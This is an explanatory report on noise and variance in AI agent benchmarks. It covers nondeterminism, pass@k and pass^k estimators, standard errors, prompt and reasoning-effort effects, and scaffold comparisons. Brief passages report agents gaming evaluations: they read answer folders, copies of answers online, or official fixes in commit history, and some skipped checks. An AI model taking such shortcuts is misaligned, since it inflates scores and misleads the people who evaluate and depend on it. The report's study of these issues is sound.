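Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the token with the highest score, identical input can produce different output because the scores vary slightly between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server processes several requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change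 the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two tokens have almost the same score.

Near-ties occur early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two trials first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. After that, the trials have different contexts, so the model's later choices can diverge further.

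In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, goes through numbered pages. Two trials at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for a particular class in one trial and to check the source code in the other. In the first trial, it searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

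This pair of trials can't prove that the wording at token 94 caused the failure, because later chance differences could have caused it. Bjarnason and colleagues also expect longer tasks to vary more, which is plausible, but they didn't compare short tasks with long ones. Both of their scaffolds keep the full history, so the results may not apply to products that summarise it.

Temperature zero didn't reduce the variation between runs in any of the six pairs in the table, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives another reason not to lower the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model answers some true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first group right and the second group wrong. Its answers no longer vary,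 but its score depends more on which questions are in the test.

### Success once, at least once and every time

Evaluators can estimate three success rates from repeated trials. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k.

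If an agent makes $n$ trials of a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate of pass@1 is $c/n$. The other two estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ trials. Evaluators then average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight trials, and $k$ is 3. Only two trials failed, so any three trials include a success and pass@3 is 1. Of the 56 ways to choose three trials, 20 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.36.

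Estimates of pass@3 and pass^3 are biased if they treat the observed rate of 0.75 as the true one, as in 1 − 0.25³ = 0.98 and 0.75³ = 0.42. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), this method underestimates pass@k on average. It overestimates pass^k on average, which makes the agent look more dependable than it is.

Two agents with the same pass@1 can be very different to work with:

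| Invented agent | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@3 (%) | Pass^3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Has an even chance on every task | 50 | 87.5 | 12.5 |

Pass@k suits work in which a check, such as a thorough set of tests for a program, can identify a correct attempt. Without one, the user has several answers and no way to tell which is right. Retrying must also be harmless, so pass@k doesn't suit a task in which every attempt sends a customer a refund. Pass^k suits customer service and other work in which every attempt needs to succeed. Pass@1 predicts the average result of single attempts and is the usual basis for comparing agents.

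The gaps are large for real agents too. With five attempts, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues give 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but the pass@5 and pass^5 here are 37.4 points apart. Elsewhere they describe the 24.9 points as the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, which fits the data.

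Newer models are also inconsistent across repeated runs. On *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work with software tools, the best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of trials. It solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 58.8% all three times. If its chance of success had been 73.8% on every task, it would have solved only about 40% of them all three times, so it does solve some tasks dependably.

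### The standard error of a success rate

If an agent attempts $n$ tasks once each and succeeds on a share $p$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A success rate of 50% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 40% to 60%.

This formula covers more than the variation between runs. Devstral-2's success rate of 63.5% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.2 points, although its reruns in nano-agent had a standard deviation of only 1.1. The difference comes from the choice of tasks, since another 500 repairs might have been easier or harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources:

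$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance from the choice of tasks} + \text{variance from reruns}$$

For Devstral-2, variation between runs accounts for about a quarter of the total variation. Wang therefore criticises Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals, which cover only the variation between runs and so are too narrow for conclusions about terminal work in general.

Counting repeated trials of a task as separate tasks can make the standard error too small. Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks ten times and always solves the same 50. Treating the 1,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.6 points, but the nine repeats of each task added no information, so the correct figure is 5 points. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by averaging each task's trials first and then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages.

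Another method is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) draws tasks at random, keeping all of each task's trials together, and repeats this 10,000 times.

Separate tasks can also be related, for example if several repairs come from the same code base. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

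### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose agent A solves 300 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 285, a difference of three points. If each agent had attempted its own random set of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 points. If both attempted the same tasks, evaluators can subtract the scores task by task, so that a task that is easy or hard for both agents cancels out. With $d_i$ as A's score minus B's on task $i$, and $\bar{d}$ as the average difference, the paired standard error is

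$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}$$

Only the tasks on which the agents disagree add much to this sum. If A alone solves 45 tasks and B alone solves 30, the standard error is 1.7 points and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so B might still be the better agent. If A alone solves 25 and B alone solves 10, the difference is again three points, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3. Published success rates don't include these counts, which is a good reason to publish the result for each task.

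Wang compared many pairs of models and found a useful rule of thumb: for two models with similar scores, the paired standard error is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one of them. From this, evaluators can work out how many tasks they need. To detect a true difference $\delta$ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, they need roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

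For success rates near 50% and a difference of three points, this comes to about 2,200 tasks.

| Number of tasks, one trial each | Smallest difference detected 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|
| 89 (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 14.8 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 |
| 2,200 | 3.0 |

In Miller's worked example, only 969 questions are needed to detect a three-point difference, but Miller assumes that a model's score on a given question never varies, which is unrealistic for agents. Miller also mistakenly gives the variance of the difference as 1/9. The assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores makes it 1/12, which reduces the number of questions to 727.

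Bjarnason and colleagues instead calculate how many runs are needed to detect a given difference. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. These numbers are consistent with the table because they apply only to performance on those 500 repairs.

Reruns help most when the agents are closely related and find the same tasks hard. Wang examined two versions of a model started from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of training. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as the variation in the models' answers. Averaging the results of five successive checkpoints turned a difference of 1.7 standard errors into one of 3.5. When two agents have different strengths, averaging helps less, and evaluators need more tasks.

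Experiments that swap the scaffold can use the variation between reruns as a baseline. Mixed-effects models can separate this variation from other sources of variance across a whole leaderboard.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

A company that relies on an agent cares how the agent fails as well as how often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

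| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task turn out the same way each time? | Agreement between five trials in outcome, actions and resources used |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope when conditions change? | Success rate with tool failures, altered data formats or reworded instructions, divided by the normal rate, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does the agent know when it has failed? | One minus the Brier score of the confidence it states afterwards |
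| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | One minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity, with GPT-4o as judge |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate, because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

A task's outcome consistency score is $(2q - 1)^2$, where $q$ is the share of trials that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five trials, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Because there are only five trials, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each would still average 0.2.

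The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran the models on 165 questions from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and files, and on 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it.

Outcomes remained inconsistent even for recent models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from one trial to the next but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but several did noticeably worse when the instructions were only reworded.

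On predictability, recent models estimated more accurately how often they succeed, but their confidence ratings were not reliably better at separating successful trials from failed ones. One measure of this separation is the chance that a successful trial gets a higher confidence rating than a failed one, where guessing would score 0.5. The 15 agents in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, score between 0.54 and 0.75. Recent models also broke fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

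Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The tracker's data partly support this conclusion. More accurate agents are generally more reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two scores, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%.

But the reliability and accuracy scales aren't equivalent. The least accurate agent already scores 0.69 for reliability, partly because it fails so consistently. Its outcome consistency is 0.80, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5, which succeeds 71% of the time. The most reliable agent is 58% closer to a perfect score than the least reliable one in reliability and 70% closer in accuracy, so reliability lags by much less on this measure than in the raw scores. The evidence for a lag is stronger on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7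 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, acknowledge that slower progress may still be fast. When they published the first version of the study, a linear extrapolation of the trend had agents reaching full reliability within three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also concede that the distinction between accuracy and reliability would be unimportant if accuracy were very high. An agent with a 95% success rate must score at least 0.81 for outcome consistency, however its failures are spread.

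The study used only one scaffold per benchmark and only 26 airline tasks. The consistency formula in its first version wrongly gave a score of zero to every task without five identical outcomes, which led to the early reports of outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. With the corrected formula, the 15 agents score between 0.55 and 0.87.

### Results that are stable and wrong

Repeating a run can't reveal an error that every run shares. The airline part of *τ-bench* originally had 50 tasks, and other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that handles the request correctly can fail all five trials and still get the highest score for consistency.

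When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty tasks, accuracy rose for every type of agent they compared, and predictability improved for nearly all of them, but consistency did not reliably change. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that predictability improves because a wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it is confident in a correct solution.

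Successes can mislead in the same way. *AgentLens* (2026) examined how coding agents with eight models reached passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified. In 10.7% of the passing trials, the agent had retried blindly, undone its own progress, skipped checks or worked in a muddled order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. Pass@1 and pass^k count these trials as full successes.

Rabanser and colleagues found a more serious flaw in the GAIA tests. The agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and some had gone straight to websites with copies of them. An agent that looked up the answer in every trial would have scored as both accurate and perfectly consistent. The researchers blocked access to these sources before the final version.

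## Experiments that change the prompt or the model's settings

If an agent's score changes after someone rewords its instructions or changes a model setting, such as reasoning effort, the cause may be that change or ordinary variation between runs. Several research groups have varied the wording or one setting while keeping the model and tasks fixed, but few repeated the unchanged version often enough to tell the two causes apart.

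### Five descriptions of one card game

Kuhn poker is a form of poker with two players and a three-card deck. In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six models play it against each other, using five descriptions of the rules. One description casts the player as a warrior in an arena, and the others use the language of a computer system, a temple, a friendly game night and a spy mission. The ranking of the models often changed with the description, even though the available moves were always the same.

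The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs out of $P$ pairs in total,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_1)(P - T_2)}}$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and the second ranking. Six models form 15 pairs. If two rankings without ties agree on 12 pairs and disagree on three, tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, exactly opposite ones −1, and unrelated ones about 0 on average.

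The five descriptions give ten pairwise tau values. Xie and colleagues show these as colours in a heat map and report "considerable dispersion", but give no figures in the text. They also don't report how much the ranking changes when the models replay the tournament with the same description. Card games involve luck, so closely matched models would sometimes swap places even then. In the paper's main experiments, GPT-4o mini's win rates varied a lot between runs with an unchanged prompt. Their standard deviation averaged 45% of the mean across five games, although one game that the model almost never won probably inflates this figure.

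The descriptions differ in content as well as style. Only the game-night version states that two players can't hold the same card, which helps a player work out what the opponent may have. The arena version urges "total psychological domination", so a model that bluffs more often after reading it may just be following instructions.

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of six video games, introduces a two-stage method to make scores depend less on who wrote the prompt. In the first stage, people write a prompt in a fixed format that contains the most recent turns with their rewards, the model's notes on earlier mistakes, and the current state of the game. In the second stage, an optimisation program called DSPy repeatedly revises the prompt based on game scores and keeps the version with the best average score across all the models. Over three runs, this reduced the variance between different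 starting prompts by 33.8% to 63.5% in games such as 2048.

The method makes the result more repeatable but not necessarily fairer, because a prompt can have the best average by helping two models a lot without helping the rest.

### Why wording matters more in some studies

Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, found that rewording the instructions had little effect on the average length of a Decrypto game, their measure of success. In this word game, one player gives hints that should let a partner work out a secret code without helping an eavesdropper. The researchers wrote five versions of each part of the instructions, which made 625 combinations, and ran 32 games over three random seeds with each combination.

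However, this Decrypto test covered only two models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Rewording is unlikely to reverse the order of two models that differ so much in size, while six closely matched poker players can change places after a small shift, so the Decrypto result doesn't contradict the poker result. Game length also had little room to vary, because a game lasts at most eight turns and the eavesdropper won most games early.

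The task itself matters too. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) took seven games from experimental economics and described each in 40 ways without changing the payoffs. For example, the person proposing a deal might be called "Player A" or "Employee 47". They fitted a formula to a model's choices under some framings, so that it predicted the model's choice from the amounts at stake. They then tested this formula on a new framing and compared it with a formula fitted directly to that framing.

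They measure the difference by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. If the distance is 0.35, the average of any score between 0 and 1 that is based on the predictions and choices can differ by at most 0.35. The table shows averages for four models.

| Game | What the player decides | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which gamble to take | 0.05 |
| Beauty contest | Which number to name, given what others may name | about 0.20 |
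| Normal-form game | Which move to choose from a table of payoffs | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a common pot | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum | How to split money if the other player can refuse | 0.48 |
| Dictator | How much to give to someone who has no say | 0.53 |
| Trust | How much to entrust to another player | 0.53 |

Framing mattered least where the choice depends largely on the numbers and most where it involves fairness or trust. The dictator game has no correct answer, so a model that gives more to a colleague than to "Player B" hasn't made a mistake. The large distances are therefore more of a concern for personality-style tests of models than for coding benchmarks. Asking the models to reason first reduced the average distance from 0.37 to 0.33, but increased it by a fifth in the ultimatum game.

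For agents with checkable tasks, the best evidence comes from the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of every task. Several models did noticeably worse with the reworded instructions, though the newest models were generally somewhat less affected than their predecessors. The robustness score slightly exaggerates the problem because it is capped at 1, the score for a model unaffected by rewording, so chance can lower a model's score below 1 but can't raise it above 1.

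Rewording a grader's instructions can also change a ranking. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model judged whether answers to reading questions were correct. Depending on the judge's prompt, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model from first to fourth. Rankings for dialogue quality were much more stable, even though that task is less objective, perhaps because the models were further apart on it.

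### Temperature, output limits and reasoning effort

Evaluators can no longer hold temperature constant across all models, because many reasoning models don't let users set it. Rabanser and colleagues had to keep the provider's default for such models.

A limit on output length can also put some models at a disadvantage. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, it never gives an answer, and the grader may count the missing answer as wrong. Lupu and colleagues allowed 750 tokens per reply for ordinary models and up to 10,000 for reasoning models, and asked again up to ten times if they couldn't find an answer in the reply. Almost every model then answered. With a very low limit for all models, those that write long replies, such as DeepSeek-R1, would have failed for reasons unrelated to the game.

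Reasoning effort has attracted the most attention. Kapoor and colleagues compared high effort with low or no reasoning for four models from 2025, on several benchmarks. Accuracy was equal or lower with higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their abstract describes this as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which counts ties as reductions. Even if none of the 21 were ties, 21 or more reductions would occur about one time in five if effort made no difference. The comparisons are good evidence that more effort did not reliably help these models, but not that it harmed them.

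*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Higher effort often increased the total number of solved tasks. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, every model failed some tasks at its highest effort setting that it had solved at its lowest. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight tasks that it had solved at high effort and solved five that it had failed.

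The researchers ran each setting only once, and a split at least as uneven as eight to five would happen by chance more than half the time. In a separate test with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The lost tasks therefore don't show that extra reasoning made those tasks harder for the model.

Two smaller studies from September 2026 also found uneven effects. *Reveree* (2026) tests agents on reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does), and *SWE-Test* (2026) tests whether they can find inputs that expose a vulnerability.

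| Study | Model and task | Success by effort setting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | High 85.4, extra-high 82.0 |
| *Reveree* | Claude Opus, reverse engineering | Low 51.7, high 48.3, extra-high 44.8 |
| *SWE-Test* | GLM-5.1, with feedback on its attempts | Low 25.0, medium 28.3, high 38.3 |
| *SWE-Test* | GLM-5.1, without feedback | Low 6.7, medium 3.3, high 18.3 |

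Claude Opus's three steadily declining rates match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so each drop may come from a single task. Without feedback, GLM-5.1's drop from low to medium effort is a difference of two trials out of 60. Its gains at high effort are larger. Newer models tend to benefit from more effort, though not at every step.

Some of that benefit may come from finding the answer rather than from better reasoning. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the commit history contained the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at extra-high effort. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

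Effort also affects cost, but less reasoning does not always cost less. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort, partly because the agent made nearly twice as many model calls. But GPT-5.6 Luna cost more than four times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, because it needed 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4. Comparing two models at one setting each can therefore mislead, and testing both at several settings and plotting success against cost is more informative.

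Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an external check fails. They report that this always matched or beat the highest setting alone. That result is almost guaranteed, because every task that fails at low effort still gets an attempt at the highest setting, and the successes at low effort also count. The method is a sensible way to use an agent when a reliable check exists, but evaluators shouldn't compare its result with another model's single attempt.

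### One shared prompt or the best prompt for each model

Giving every model the same prompt takes little effort and is easy to reproduce, but it can make the comparison unfair because the prompt may happen to suit one model. Claude models, for instance, tend to respond well to prompts that mark their parts with XML tags. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that returned empty values when asked to extract data from delivery notes. A revised prompt fixed this, so the original score reflected a misunderstanding of the prompt more than an inability to read the documents.

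One study used a program to tune the instructions separately for each of five models from 2024, on eight sets of single-turn tasks. The average rank correlation (tau) between the models' rankings before and after tuning was only 0.23. It was 0.95 for sorting requests to a digital assistant and −0.40 for answering consultancy questions. On school mathematics, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, rose to first place after tuning.

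These numbers probably overstate the effect of tuning. With five models and no ties, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.8, and the researchers didn't repeat the tuning to see how much its results vary. But other evidence also suggests that the prompt can decide close comparisons. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), the best of several prompting methods changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. Smaller open models gained more than o3-mini, which still had the best average rank.

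The main objection to tuning is that the score then depends on the tuner's work as well as on the model. Xie and colleagues' method, which plays 2,000 practice games for each task, raised GPT-4o mini's average win rate from 25.1% to 49.5%. A developer who tuned only one model this thoroughly could make it beat a better one. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults changed the ranking.

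Sharing a prompt tuned on one model doesn't solve the problem either. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini's tuned prompt and notes to two other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved in all three games tested, but Grok 4 Fast improved in one and got worse in two.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always grade every model's work by the same criteria. How strictly they should standardise the prompts and settings that produce the work depends on what they want to know. Lupu and colleagues similarly treat the prompt as part of the environment for a general-purpose agent, but as part of the agent itself for a specialist one. Someone who will use a model without adjusting anything needs results from a shared prompt. A company that will spend weeks refining its prompts needs results from tuned prompts, as do people who assess a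 model's risks.

### A workable design

Evaluators can measure both. They write several reasonable prompts before seeing any scores and run every model with each prompt. They also rerun at least one prompt unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. Then they tune a prompt for each model, using the same method and budget, and test it on tasks not used for tuning.

Evaluators should define the tuning budget precisely. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, one tuning method used about 900 output tokens per game and another used about 354,000, so readers can't tell from "we tuned every prompt" how much tuning was done. Evaluators should also record the prompt versions they rejected.

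As a starting point, the Network suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, then using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. For a small benchmark, this leaves too few tasks for the final score. A quarter of Terminal-Bench 2.0 is 22 tasks, and a success rate of 50% on 22 tasks has a standard error of almost 11 percentage points. Evaluators could instead divide the tasks into four groups, tune on three and test on the fourth, and repeat this until each group has been used for testing. This uses all 89 tasks for the final score but requires four rounds of tuning per model.

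Finally, the report should include the spread across prompts as well as the average. In this invented example, two models attempt the same 500 tasks with five prompts:

| Prompt | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| 2 | 55 | 48 | 7 |
| 3 | 49 | 51 | −2 |
| 4 | 57 | 49 | 8 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| Average | 52.6 | 50.0 | 2.6 |

An evaluator would report a clear win for A using only prompt 4, but would put B ahead using only prompt 3. A's lead has a standard deviation of 4.8 points across prompts. If each model's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between reruns, as was typical in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, chance alone would give the lead a standard deviation of only about 2.1, so the wording very probably matters. The 95% interval for A's average lead with similar prompts runs from about −3 to 9 points. Adding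 more prompts would narrow this interval, but rerunning the same five would barely change it.

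## Experiments that change the scaffold around the model

Rewording a prompt changes one part of the scaffold. Replacing the whole scaffold also changes the tools, the error messages that reach the model, and what happens when the conversation gets too long. In some experiments, replacing the scaffold halved a model's score, while in others it changed the score no more than running the same agent again.

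### Large gaps between scaffolds

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran many models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds: SWE-Agent, which is built for software repair, and the HAL Generalist Agent, which is meant to work on any benchmark. The leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lists scores of 68% and 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Zhang and colleagues identify the higher one as SWE-Agent's. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini at low effort scored 54% and 6%, so o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5 in one scaffold and lower in the other.

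Nearly all of these scores come from a single run, and two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with the same setup differed by 14 points. Chance could therefore explain the order of GPT-5 and o4-mini, which depends on three or four tasks, but it can't plausibly explain a 34-point gap, which is more than three standard errors even with only 50 tasks. The higher score also cost more to get. Running Sonnet 4.5 cost $506 in SWE-Agent and $128 in the general scaffold, before any discount for cached input.

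On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the Princeton team's scaffold for the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, where it scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that correcting the grading raised this score to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. Only the rise from 42% to 78% measures the effect of the scaffold. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* lists a hand-corrected score for this agent alone, so the gap between 42% and 95% also includes the effect of better grading.

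| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4 | 62.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 |

Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but the gap was only four tasks, with one run in each scaffold. The team offers two possible explanations for why Opus 4.5 did so much better in Claude Code, but tested neither. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but held back stronger ones. Higher spending does not explain the improvement, since Opus 4.5 cost $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent.

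*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 work tasks, giving partial credit for unfinished work. The best and worst scaffolds were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart for nine of the models, and 39.2 points apart for Qwen3.8-27B. Six of the seven scaffolds had the best score with at least one model.

Yao and colleagues tried each combination only once, which makes the smaller gaps hard to interpret. The highest and lowest of seven scores will differ even if all seven scaffolds are equally good. If scores varied between reruns with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the expected gap would be about four points. They also picked the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this changed the mean score by no more than 0.14 points, although the share of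 tasks with full credit rose by about 2.6 points.

The gap for Qwen3.8-27B is much too large to be due to chance, and the trajectories explain part of it. In Goose, the scaffold where it scored lowest, the model repeatedly called a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through the command line. Even after finding the information it needed, Qwen sometimes kept reconsidering details and never wrote the required files.

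### The argument for disclosing the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone who compares models on long tasks should disclose the scaffold. They want every score to come with a card that describes the scaffold's limits, tools, context handling, control loop, logging, checks and permissions. To compare models, evaluators should either run all of them in one disclosed scaffold or run each of them in several. The smallest design that does both has two models and two scaffolds.

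They also make the stronger claim that among leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. To test this, they ran three such models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold has no retries or checks. The improved one shortens the context and retries failed tool calls, and the full one adds self-checks and can return to an earlier state.

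| Model | Minimal (%) | Improved (%) | Full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. This result is largely due to the design, because the researchers picked models that were close together on a leaderboard and built scaffolds that differed on purpose. Three good scaffolds and three unequal models could easily have produced the opposite result. The ranking of the models also changed between scaffolds, but Kimi K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold was one trial in 200.

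The case for disclosing scaffolds holds whether they usually matter a lot or a little, because a reader who sees two scores from two unnamed scaffolds can't tell what made the difference. Some people would rather have every evaluator use the same scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept this as one valid method, as long as evaluators say which scaffold they used.

### Swapping the scaffold compared with rerunning it

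In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested whether switching scaffolds changes results more than rerunning the same scaffold does. They ran seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use daily. Claude Code and OpenCode have tools for reading and editing files, give the model a long set of standing instructions, and shorten the conversation when it grows too long. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and never shortens the conversation.

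The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in two sets. The hard set contains the 45 repairs that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour. The large set contains 447 others, of which 445 could be scored. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four attempted the large one. The agents had no internet access because many had looked up the official fix in earlier runs, which Liu and Han discarded.

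The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each agent solved in each run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
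| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

No scaffold was best with every model. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent each came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the largest difference between two scaffolds was 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for every difference included zero. Differences for single models were larger and favored different scaffolds. Claude Code beat OpenCode by 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, and OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

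Liu and Han also counted flips, which are tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the hard set, a rerun and a change of scaffold each flipped a median of 13% of the tasks, while a change of model flipped 26%. Agents edited largely the same files after a change of scaffold as after a rerun.

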